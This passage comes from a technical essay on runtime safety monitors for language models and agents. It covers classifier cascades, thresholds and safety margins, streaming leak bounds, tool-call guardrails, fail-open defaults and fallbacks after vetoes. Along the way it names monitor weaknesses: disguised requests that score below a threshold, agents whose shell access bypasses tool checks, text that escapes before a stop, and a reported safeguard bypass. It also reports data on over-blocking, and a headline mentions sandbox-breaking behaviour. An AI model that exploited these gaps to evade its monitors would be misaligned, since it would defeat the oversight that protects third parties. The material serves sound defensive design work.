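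In the final design by Cunningham and colleagues, an activation probe reads the generator's hidden states during every exchange. If its score crosses the first threshold, a separate language model examines the request and the reply together. The system then combines the two scores:

*z* = 0.55 *z*_probe + 0.45 *z*_classifier

It vetoes the exchange if *z* crosses a second threshold. In December 2025 the team ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges for an extra check, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. It would have allowed more than 99% of the exchanges the probe escalated.

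The paper compares four designs. The last column counts attacks that drew substantial answers to more than five forbidden questions from the protected model.

| Design | Compute, relative to the older design | Refusals in live traffic | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads request and reply | 150% | 0.038% | 0.9 |
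| Two stages, both language models | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.5 |

Anthropic reports that the final design adds about 1% compute and cuts refusals by 87%. The 87% compares its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The fall is about a third when measured against the 0.073% for the older design in the table, and both intermediate designs refused less often than the final one. The probe's clear gain is in compute. The security figures for the four designs are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries, so chance could explain the differences between the last three.

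The second stage of a cascade can't catch harmful exchanges that the first stage lets through. If the first-stage probe escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the stronger second-stage classifier vetoes 95% of those, the system detects 93%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold of their two-model cascade low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which meant escalating about 10% of traffic.

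The second stage can also undo part of the first stage's work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a two-stage classifier checks commands before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both error rates for each stage. The first stage has instructions to err on the side of blocking and answers only yes or no. The second stage gives the same model the same material and asks it to reason carefully.

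| | Harmless commands blocked | Dangerous real commands missed | Invented data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false positives and more than doubled the misses. The test included only 52 dangerous real commands, so the 17% miss rate represents about nine of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no wording that improved the results overall.

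Anthropic has since added two-stage checks to other models. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 uses a probe followed by a second model, and it hands over cybersecurity requests less often than Fable 5 does.

A monitor that only selects conversations for later review can use a lower threshold than one that blocks them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) has Claude assess each conversation right after it responds. On Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. Blocking at that threshold would stop 10,000 of every million harmless conversations, while sending them to reviewers would interrupt no users. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, which also makes errors.

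### The safety margin

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, June 2026) divides cybersecurity requests into four groups: clearly benign, probably benign, ambiguous and clearly harmful. Fable 5's classifiers block the ambiguous and clearly harmful requests, and deliberately block the probably benign ones too. Anthropic calls this extra range of blocked requests the *safety margin*, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

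The margin allows for errors by the classifier and for users who try to mislead it. Suppose clearly harmful requests usually score about 0.9, but a skilled attacker can disguise one so that it scores 0.7. A threshold of 0.8 lets the disguised request through, while a threshold of 0.5 stops it. An attacker who gets slightly past the lower threshold reaches only material that is probably harmless. But the lower threshold also vetoes every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones.

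The terrain buffer in Auto GCAS has a similar purpose, but it is a distance above the ground, which engineers can compare with the errors in the terrain map. A classifier's score has no physical unit, so the operator can only find out whether a margin is wide enough by having people attack the system. A new kind of attack may require a wider margin.

### How Anthropic tuned Fable's classifiers

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. Most biology and chemistry requests went to the fallback model, then Opus 4.8. Anthropic said its priority was to release the model safely and as soon as it could, even with overly broad safeguards. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined the company the month before, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Fortune, 2026).

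The 5% figure includes both correct and false vetoes and is an average over all users. Someone using Fable mainly for biology would have gotten the fallback most of the time.

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended access and trained a new classifier. On 30 June it announced that Fable 5 would return the next day and that the new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It said the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase.

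The 99% applies to one technique and is little evidence about misses in general. It is also unclear how much the extra vetoes improved safety. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, which receives the blocked requests, could find the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report. The best argument for the change is that closing a gap in the safety margin keeps attackers further from the capabilities that only Fable has.

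Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because useful and dangerous work can look alike. For example, to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reports that a later update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing.

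Raising the threshold alone would have let through more requests of every kind. Instead, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork now reach Fable far more often. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the fallback, so Fable remains unsuitable for professional drug development.

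According to Anthropic, by September false-positive rates were lowest for the classifiers covering biology, the development of advanced AI models, and *distillation* (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs). These are the only three categories in which Anthropic charges customers for requests blocked before any output. Users with cybersecurity questions should still expect high fallback rates. In November, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considered its safeguards as strong as the previous model's.

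The 85% and 55% reductions are in the number of vetoes, which can fall because a classifier has improved or because it blocks less of everything. For the biology update, Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research. "Generally" is imprecise, so an auditor would also want the detection rates of the old and new classifiers on the same set of harmful requests, and the false-positive rate of each.

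### When an intervention is a nuisance

Aviation engineers treat unwanted interventions as a design failure with a definition of its own. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, describe a *nuisance* as an intervention that is unnecessary, untimely or interruptive. A nuisance-free recovery is "timely and aggressive", and they express this as two conditions. The aircraft's path must come down exactly to the safety buffer without entering it:

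min over *t* of | *h*_aircraft(*t*) − *h*_terrain(*t*) | = *h*_buffer

Here *h* is height and *t* is time. At least one control must also stay at its permitted limit until the aircraft reaches its closest point to the ground. A gentle early pull-up that avoids the crash still counts as a nuisance, because the pilot could have waited and pulled harder. In 850 simulated dives, the design avoided the ground 849 times without nuisance activations.

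To set a threshold for text, a designer can adapt the method behind the 1.5-second limit in Auto GCAS. Hobbs and colleagues describe how pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated its timing. For a biology classifier, the designer could show working biologists borderline requests and ask whether they would answer each one for a stranger. If nearly all of them would answer a request, vetoing it counts as a nuisance. Hobbs and colleagues also suggest comparing systems by how often they intervene and how much they change the command. For a chat system, the second measure could be how much worse the fallback's answer is than the generator's.

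More false alarms are acceptable when people have a good alternative. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors. An unnecessary recovery by Auto GCAS can ruin a flight, so false alarms must be very rare. A lift door that fails to detect a person can injure them, but one that reopens for no reason does little harm because people can take the stairs. Many of Fable's false vetoes also do little harm, because the user still gets an answer from the fallback. But a pharmacologist who needs what only Fable can do has no such alternative.

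### How widely to block

One argument for a low threshold is that a false veto wastes a few minutes, while one miss could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic also argues that holding Fable 5 back until its biology classifier was precise would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including the great majority who never ask about biology. A broad classifier let those users have the model while the research continued.

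The counterargument is that people switch off protection that annoys them, as one pilot predicted would happen with Auto GCAS. Before auto mode, for example, Claude Code asked users to approve risky commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written their own rules to let commands through, and almost all of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

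Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because they were in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake. Still, the decline within sessions fits the idea that frequent interruptions make people less attentive.

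These results concern requests for approval, and a veto may have a different effect. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions contained a blocked command, twice the ceiling that Anthropic gave for Fable at launch. Gusto had adopted auto mode because constant approval prompts were driving its engineers to bypass the checks altogether. A block in auto mode usually disrupts the work little, since the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. The disruption from each veto may matter more than the frequency of vetoes.

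The two arguments also apply to different people. Auto GCAS protects the pilot, who wants to survive but can switch it off, so its designers had to make it acceptable to pilots. Fable's classifiers protect third parties from the user, and Anthropic offers no setting that turns them off. A frustrated user can only rephrase, accept the fallback or go to another company's model. A developer who adds an optional monitor to a product can, like the pilot, remove it if it causes too much trouble. The operator of an optional monitor should therefore count the protection lost when people disable it. If a strict setting detects 99% of harmful actions but 30% of users switch it off, it stops about 69% overall, assuming that harm is spread evenly among users. A looser setting that detects 90% and keeps 95% of its users stops about 86%.

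The threshold may not need to be the same for everyone. Auto GCAS has a normal mode and a "min" mode, in which the pilot accepts a smaller buffer to fly low. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is to verify people before relaxing the safeguards, through programmes for life scientists and cybersecurity professionals. Verification changes the base rate of harmful requests. In the earlier example, 100 requests in a million were harmful and about 2% of vetoes were correct. If only one request in a million from verified users is harmful, about 0.02% of vetoes at the same threshold are correct, and the operator has good reason to raise the threshold for them. The base rate stays lower only while the identity checks keep out impostors and stolen accounts.

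## Decide what the monitor reads and when it can act

Besides setting the threshold, the designer must decide where to place the monitor, because a veto can't stop an email the agent has already sent. The table compares the four usual positions.

| Position | What the monitor can read | Delay it adds | What has already happened when it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before generation | The request and its context | One check | Nothing |
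| During streaming | The context and the reply so far | None, or one chunk of text plus one check if the system holds text back | The user may have part of the reply |
| After a complete answer | The context and the whole reply | None, or the whole writing time plus one check if the system holds the reply back | The user may have the whole reply |
| Before a tool call | The exact action and its details | One check for each call | Earlier calls have taken effect, but this one hasn't |

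Only a check before generation can stop a request before the generator does anything. But the monitor must judge the request without seeing the answer, and people disagree about how to do that. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of monitors from Alibaba's Qwen team with a middle category, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. The monitors were measured with F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful texts caught. When controversial prompts were counted as unsafe, the largest monitor scored 91.4 on one public set of labelled prompts and 68.8 on another. Counting those prompts as safe changed the scores to 76.0 and 81.3. The labels conflicted less for replies than for prompts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some labellers pass a borderline prompt because they expect the model to answer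 it safely, while others would block it before it reaches the model.

A monitor that checks the complete answer has the most information. But the operator must then either show the reply first and withdraw it later if it fails the check, or make the user wait, as Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Judgment to Interference*. At 60 tokens a second, a 600-token answer takes ten seconds to write, so a user who could have started reading almost at once would wait ten seconds plus the time for the check.

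### Leave the fallback time to work

In control engineering, a switch has to leave the backup enough time to prevent the failure, as in Auto GCAS and SOTER. The same reasoning gives a condition for any monitor that works while the generator carries on:

Δ + *c* + *f* ≤ *W*

Here Δ is the longest time between checks, *c* is the time a check takes, and *f* is the time the fallback needs to undo a harmful step. *W* is how long after the step the fallback can still undo it.

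Suppose a shopping agent orders the wrong item, and the shop accepts cancellations for 30 minutes. The monitor reviews new orders every 20 minutes and takes one minute to judge them, and the fallback takes two minutes to cancel. The total is at most 23 minutes, so the fallback can cancel any bad order in time. If a person judges the orders instead and needs 15 minutes, the total can reach 37 minutes and some cancellations will come too late. Reviewing orders every 10 minutes reduces the maximum to 27 minutes.

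For an email or an irreversible payment, *W* is zero, so the system has to hold the action until the check finishes, however fast the monitor is. For text on a screen, *W* is short and hard to estimate, because the user may have read or copied a paragraph before the app deletes it, and a program that receives the text may have saved it.

### How much text gets out before a stop

Suppose the generator writes 60 tokens a second and the monitor checks the reply every 50 tokens. Each check takes half a second, and the user sees the text as the generator writes it. In the worst case, a harmful passage starts just after the text covered by one check. Another 50 tokens appear before the next check starts, and 30 more appear while it runs. The user therefore gets up to 80 tokens, or about 60 words, before the stop. In general, the most that can get out is

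*N* = *n* + *rc*

where *n* is the number of tokens between checks, *r* is the generator's speed in tokens per second and *c* is the time a check takes in seconds. This assumes that the monitor recognises the harm at the first opportunity.

Checking every 10 tokens would reduce the leak to 40 tokens, but the monitor would have to start six checks a second and run three at a time. Doubling the generator's speed would increase the leak from 80 tokens to 110. Upgrading to a faster model can therefore weaken the protection even if nobody changes the monitor, so this design loses some of the independence from the generator that makes runtime assurance attractive.

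The alternative is to *buffer* the text, which means holding each chunk back until it passes the check. In the example, the first words appear after 1.3 seconds, because writing 50 tokens takes 0.8 seconds and checking them takes 0.5. After that, the text arrives at the normal average speed, because each check finishes before the next chunk is complete. But a buffer doesn't help when a chunk looks harmless until later text reveals its purpose.

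Cloud providers offer both designs. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes a default mode that buffers and checks each chunk, and an *asynchronous* mode that releases tokens immediately while the filter runs separately. In asynchronous mode, Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, which is roughly 250 tokens, or three times the leak in the example above. In Microsoft's example, a user requests the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The filter stops the reply with a verdict on characters 65 to 1,056, but the app has already received all of that text.

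Microsoft recommends that apps using asynchronous filtering remove flagged text from the screen themselves. It suggests this mode for internal programming tools and creative writing, and the buffered default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. In November 2023, Microsoft offered asynchronous filtering only to customers it had approved, because some harmful text might get through. Any customer can now turn it on.

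Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also buffers by default, according to its *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. For agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks, or about a dozen tokens. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, a guide to software that passes replies to Amazon's filter, uses a longer interval of 50 tokens as its example, which requires fewer checks. Kong's software checks only the user's input by default, so a short interval for replies may have no effect unless the developer changes that setting.

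### Monitors that read a reply as it forms

A monitor trained on complete replies can do badly on unfinished ones. Li and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter classifier on complete replies. It wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless replies when they ran it on the full text, and 37% when they ran it on the growing text after every token.

They then built a streaming monitor trained on labels for individual words as well as whole replies. To create the word labels, a language model marked the harmful sentences, and a program labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. During training, one part of the network scores each token and another classifies the whole reply, with a penalty when the two disagree. Only the part that scores tokens is used after training. The seven-billion-parameter version caught 97% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless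 ones.

This monitor stops a reply once it has counted *k* harmful tokens. As Li and colleagues raised *k*, the share of flags that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful replies caught fell from about 99% to 91%. A higher *k* also lets more harmful words through before the monitor stops the reply. On average, the monitor stopped harmful replies after 18% of their tokens. It may have stopped them this early largely because it also reads the prompt, and almost 99% of the harmful replies in the dataset answered harmful prompts. When a harmless prompt leads to a harmful reply, the prompt gives the monitor no warning.

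Zhao and colleagues located the start of the harm in a harmful reply by cutting the reply off after each token and having several language models continue it. They marked a token as the start if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model judged the text so far to be unsafe already. Their streaming monitor, Qwen3Guard-Stream, scores every token and flags a reply only after two suspicious tokens in a row, which prevents some false alarms.

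The version that reads replies as they are generated scores on average about two points lower than the version that reads complete replies. In 86% of 813 test replies, its first flag fell in the sentence that human annotators had marked as the first unsafe one. In about 67% of 569 replies that included the generator's reasoning, it detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens, or about two seconds at 60 tokens a second. If the user can't see the reasoning, that delay does no harm as long as the flag comes before the answer starts.

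Scoring each token once also uses less computing power than rerunning a complete-reply monitor after every chunk, because each rerun processes all the earlier text again. For a 960-token reply checked every 32 tokens, the complete-reply monitor would process 14,880 tokens in total.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *NExT-Guard* that monitors trained on token labels tend to stop replies too early. They chose 300 replies in which the unsafe part was easy to locate, had people mark the first unsafe token in each, and compared its position with where each monitor stopped the reply. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the monitor from Li and colleagues both often fired before the unsafe text appeared, which Fang and colleagues attribute to overreacting to single keywords. This is compatible with the 86% result, because a flag in the right sentence can still come before the unsafe words.

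Their own method, NExT-Guard, needs no token labels. It starts with a monitor for complete replies and uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a model's hidden states into simpler features. It selects the features, typically 32, that differ most between safe and unsafe examples, and computes their weighted sum at each token. NExT-Guard stopped close to the points people had marked. Its average F1 on three sets of replies was 84.3, against 77.0 for the best earlier streaming monitor. But the whole lead came from one set, where it scored 88.8 against 63.7. On another set it scored lower, 81.2 against 84.6.

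The best time to stop a reply that is about to give instructions for making a poison is before the first instruction. But the same early stop is a false positive if the reply would have explained how to treat poisoning. A designer therefore needs to test the monitor on harmless replies about dangerous subjects, as well as measure where it stops harmful ones.

Activation probes can make the check itself very fast. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, compare the total delay of the two designs:

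separate filters: *L* = *T*_input + *T*_generator + *T*_output + 2*T*_network

probe: *L* = max(*T*_generator, *T*_probe)

Separate filters run one after another, so their delays add up, while a probe runs alongside the generator. Khatri and colleagues cite delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for separate monitors and measured less than one millisecond for their probe. At that speed, checking after every token would let about one token through in the example above. But they trained the probe to recognise harmful prompts in a single model and did not test how well it stops a reply partway through.

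Streaming and buffering also work together. Zhao and colleagues combined their monitor with a 40-token buffer. When the monitor flags something, the system discards the flagged text and the generator tries again, up to five times. With a small Qwen model, the share of replies that another model judged safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. The retries delayed replies by an average of 70 tokens, or just over a second at 60 tokens a second.

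Without a buffer, the user keeps the text sent before the monitor stopped the reply. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes this case for developers, whose software receives the start of a reply and then the stop reason "refusal". Any fallback then has to deal with a half-finished answer.

### When an action can't be undone

A veto that arrives a second late can matter much more when an agent is taking actions than when a model is only putting a few extra words on a screen. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, starts its input checks at the same time as the agent by default. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the agent may already have used tools by the time a check triggers. Suppose the check takes two seconds and the agent sends an email after one and a half. The monitor correctly vetoes the request, but the email went out half a second earlier. The developer can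 change one setting to make the agent wait for the check, which in this example would delay its start by two seconds.

Even then, the input check covers only the user's request to the first agent, and the toolkit's output checks cover only the last agent's final answer. If one agent plans a purchase, a second pays and a third reports back, neither check examines the payment. *Tool guardrails*, which run before and after individual tool calls, can examine it. They cover functions the developer has defined, but not the built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and editing files. An agent with shell access can therefore bypass the gate, which breaks one of the premises of a Simplex guarantee.

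OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to put the check next to the tool that causes the effect. Developers can also require human approval for a tool. The system then records the proposed action, saves the task's state and resumes when a person has decided. Because the action waits for that decision, a slow reviewer delays the task but can't be too late to stop the action.

A tool guardrail that runs after the call cannot prevent the action, but it can still limit the consequences. If a database lookup returns a password, the guardrail can replace the result before the generator receives it.

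The designer must also choose what happens when the check itself fails. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends blocking the action if the review times out. By default, OpenAI's separate Guardrails library instead continues as if the check had passed when a check can't run, for example because the developer misspelled the name of the monitor's model. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe mode", although engineers usually use "fail-safe" for a system that moves to a safe state when something breaks. A stricter setting raises an error instead. An auditor can find out how a system handles a failed check by disabling the monitor and trying an action that it should block.

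### Vetoes caused by text the user never typed

Fable's classifiers check everything the generator reads. According to Anthropic, this includes memory from earlier conversations, files, web search results and content from *connectors*, which link Claude to other services. A user who types only "Summarise this folder" might get a veto because one of the files is a toxicology report.

The monitor should read more than the user's first message, because a harmful request can be in an attached file and a web page can contain hidden instructions for an agent. The input checks in OpenAI's toolkit read only that first message, so they miss both.

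The drawback is that the user may not know what caused the veto or how to remove the cause. Anthropic suggests editing the previous message before trying Fable again, but that won't help if the cause is in a file or in memory. Developers face the same problem with agents. Anthropic tells them to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or clear the conversation, because otherwise the refusals will continue. If an agent opens a web page that triggers a veto, every later step may fail until the developer's software removes that page from the context. Someone could deliberately put text that triggers a veto on a page to stop agents from processing it.

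An operator can trace the cause of a veto by scoring the request again with a different document left out each time. If removing one document drops the score below the threshold, that document probably triggered the veto. A record of these causes would also show how many vetoes come from material that users did not write.

### Harm that builds up over several turns

A monitor also misses harm if it reads too little of the conversation. Ramnauth and colleagues give the example of a mental-health support agent told to recommend professional help when a user seems at risk of self-harm. The signs may build up over several messages. A user might mention sleeping badly, later say they have given away their dog, and then thank the agent for everything. Each message could score well below the monitor's threshold, even though the three together would worry almost any reader.

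Reading even two messages together can help. Cunningham and colleagues found that one classifier for both the request and the reply outperformed two separate ones. Longer conversations are harder to cover. Li and colleagues trained their monitor on at most 4,096 tokens, about 3,000 words, and a long chat soon exceeds that.

Ramnauth and colleagues use a second model to check each proposed reply against rules for the whole interaction. If a reply breaks a rule, the system can block it, have the main model write another, or steer the conversation elsewhere. They tried this in small talk, in autism therapy at home, and in calming pupils at school. In settings like these, there may be no single harmful reply to block. The monitor has to act while a change of tone or a suggestion to call someone can still help. That may be several turns before any one message looks dangerous.

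## Choose what takes over after a veto

In a Simplex system, engineers trust the backup more than any other part. For Auto GCAS, they designed the roll and pull-up in advance and tested it in flight.

No fallback language model comes with such evidence. Operators believe the fallback is safer than the generator because it is less capable or because its developers trained it differently, but either reason can be wrong for a particular request.

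Suppose a parent writes that a toddler has swallowed drain cleaner and asks what it does to the body. A classifier flags the message as toxicology. The table compares six fallbacks.

| Fallback | What should make it safe | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | People have reviewed every word in advance | The parent gets no help in an emergency |
| Minimally changed output | A filter removes only what scores as harmful | Removing one word can reverse a warning |
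| Safer completion, such as first aid and a helpline number | The answer is acceptable whoever is asking | It may omit what the parent needs or keep something harmful |
| Weaker model | It can't give expert help with a poisoning | It may give wrong first-aid advice |
| More careful model | It has special training or reasons for longer | It is slower, and a user can still mislead it |
| Human | A person can ask questions and take responsibility | Nobody may be free in time |

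### When refusing causes the harm

A fixed refusal is the only one of these fallbacks that an operator can check completely, because its text never changes. But it is safe only if nothing gets worse while the system does nothing. Pandya and colleagues used three simulated settings to test what happens when things do get worse. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a one-billion-parameter Llama model they trained on the outcomes of actions, such as collisions. It acts as both monitor and fallback.

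In the first setting, a language model steers a car along a track with two obstacles. It reads a text description of the car's position and chooses left, right or straight ahead every half-second. The car moves at a constant speed, so it can't brake. The researchers first let each candidate fallback drive the whole way.

| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference controller with exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
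| Small model trained to copy the reference | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Small model trained on another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 22.3% | 72.5% |

Models about 70 times the size of ReGuard failed roughly four times as often. Newer models may drive better, but the result shows that general ability doesn't make a model a good fallback for a task it hasn't been trained on.

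ReGuard monitored less reliably than it drove. It approved 99% of the actions from which its fallback recovered, but flagged only 56% of those from which the fallback failed. It therefore overestimated what its fallback could do, which leads a monitor to switch too late.

Next, the researchers had each guardrail step in only when it detected danger in another model's driving. For comparison, they used Llama Guard, a text classifier from Meta, which they retrained on 200,000 driving examples. Llama Guard had the lowest failure rate, but only because its one fallback, refusing to act, ended the simulation. A real car would have kept moving towards the obstacle. No more cars reached the goal with Llama Guard than with the driving models alone. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three driving models, without being retrained for each one.

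Giving Llama Guard a good fallback, the small model that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when driving alone, did not substantially improve success. Llama Guard had learned to recognise only actions that cause a collision at the next step, when it is often too late to steer away. A designer therefore has to choose the fallback and the switching criterion together. The evaluation must also follow each case past the veto, since counting failures alone made the stop fallback look best.

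The second setting is a shopping site. The cart holds up to ten items, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove at most five items before checkout. If it does nothing, the user overspends. ReGuard and GPT-4o each kept seven of eight carts within budget, while three untrained Llama models kept four or five. In one example, the largest Llama model removed items but left more expensive ones in the cart. With only eight carts, this is weak evidence that the training helped, but GPT-4o's result suggests a general model can be an adequate fallback for a familiar task.

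In the third setting, the guardrail can only advise a driver, which the researchers simulated with another language model. They tested one driver with no special instructions and another that follows advice only if it sounds urgent and otherwise does something different. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal safely.

| Simulated driver | No adviser | ReGuard advises when it detects danger | Untrained model advises at every step | ReGuard advises at every step |
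|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 44.9% | 64.2% | 82.4% | 84.9% |
| Follows only urgent advice | 26.4% | 41.6% | 42.9% | 53.3% |

When ReGuard stepped in only at signs of danger, failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4% for the first driver but only from 67.8% to 57.1% for the reluctant one. It stepped in often, at 62% and 72% of the steps. The researchers also supplied the correct steering choice, so this setting mainly tests how persuasively a model words its advice, not its judgement. A chat fallback also depends on people, since "Call an ambulance" protects the toddler only if the parent calls one.

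These experiments support the claim that refusing can cause harm when the situation gets worse by itself, as with a moving car or a cart on its way to checkout. They don't show that refusals are harmful in most chats. Someone who can't get an answer to a chemistry question is usually no worse off than before. For each kind of veto, the designer should work out what would happen if the system did nothing for the next few minutes. The consequences may be serious for the parent, and also when an agent has taken money out of one account and not yet paid it into another.

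### Changing the output as little as possible

A filter keeps most of the generator's output because it changes it only as much as safety requires. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes filters that correct a model's commands in this way before a machine carries them out.

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, applied the same idea to text. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then draws one. The filter acts between these two steps. It uses a score *h*(*x*) that is positive when the text *x* is acceptable and negative when it isn't, and allows a token *t* only if

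*h*(*x* + *t*) ≥ *γh*(*x*)

where *x* + *t* is the text with the token added. The designer sets *γ* between 0 and 1. At 0, the text only has to stay acceptable. At 1, the score may never fall. The allowed tokens keep their relative probabilities:

*Q*(*t*) = *P*(*t*) / *Z* for allowed tokens, and 0 for all others

*P* is the original probability and *Z* is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose the model gives "attack" 50%, "visit" 30% and "call" 20%. If the filter forbids "attack", "visit" rises to 60% and "call" to 40%.

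This is the smallest possible change in one precise sense, as Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, prove. They measure change by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the filter it works out as

*D*(*Q* ‖ *P*) = −log *Z*

Any other distribution *Q*′ over the allowed tokens has a divergence of −log *Z* + *D*(*Q*′ ‖ *Q*). The second term is never negative, so the smallest possible divergence is −log *Z*, which depends only on how much probability the filter removes. Forbidding "attack" in the example gives 0.69. Forbidding "not" when it has a probability of 1% gives only 0.01, even if the sentence needed that word to be a warning.

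In one experiment, the goal was to keep text cheerful. The researchers took 50 positive openings of Reddit posts that Llama 3 continued in a less positive tone, and had another language model rate the results.

| Setting | Positive tone | Naturalness | Tokens rejected per text | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.242 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.114 |
| *γ* = 0 | 0.368 | 0.358 | 368 | 0.141 |
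| *γ* = 1 | 0.660 | 0.324 | about 10,500 | 0.548 |

The strictest setting made the text much more positive, but writing it took nearly five times as long. One sample ended in a string of hashtags that included "#lovely #fun #easter #eaa". Each token was the smallest change that satisfied the rule, but the tokens together no longer formed a sentence.

A filter that scores unfinished text can also reject a good sentence because of how it starts. Miyaoka and Inoue give the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" To address this, they generate several tokens at a time, three in their test, and score them together.

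Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, instead estimate the probability *V* that the finished reply will be safe if the model carries on as usual. Their filter allows a token only if *V* is at least a threshold *c*. If the estimates were exact, the share of safe replies that the filter disturbs for a given prompt would be at most

*c* / (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

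where *p* is the probability that the unfiltered model answers that prompt safely. The bound holds because a reply that ends safely can only rarely look very likely to end badly on the way. With *p* at 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 disturbs at most 11% of safe replies, and a threshold of 0.8 at most 44%.

The estimates come from a probe on the model's hidden states, and the probe makes errors. The researchers therefore collect known safe replies, record the lowest value of *V* in each, and set *c* so that only a chosen share of these values fall below it. Even with a poor probe, the share for new safe replies stays within this limit as long as they resemble the collected ones. However, a poor probe forces a lower *c*, so the filter protects less. The table shows the results on one set of conversations.

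| Limit on disturbing safe replies | Replies left unchanged | Judged safe | Judged helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| 25% | 64% | 89.5% | 47.5% |
| 45% | 44% | 93.5% | 45.0% |
| 85% | 13% | 96.0% | 42.0% |

The judge rated 84% of unfiltered replies safe, so the 5% limit brought no measurable gain. The loss of helpfulness at stricter settings is partly intended, because the judge, as instructed, counted compliance with a harmful request as helpful.

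The averages don't show how strange some individual replies were. When a user asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the unfiltered model offered advice on heists. The filter turned this into advice for jewellery collectors, which is safe but doesn't answer the user's question. When another user asked about petrol bombs, the unfiltered model declined. The filtered reply began with the same words but started describing the device mid-sentence. In theory, filtering never lowers the probability of a safe reply if the estimates are exact, but an individual filtered reply can still be less safe than the one it replaces.

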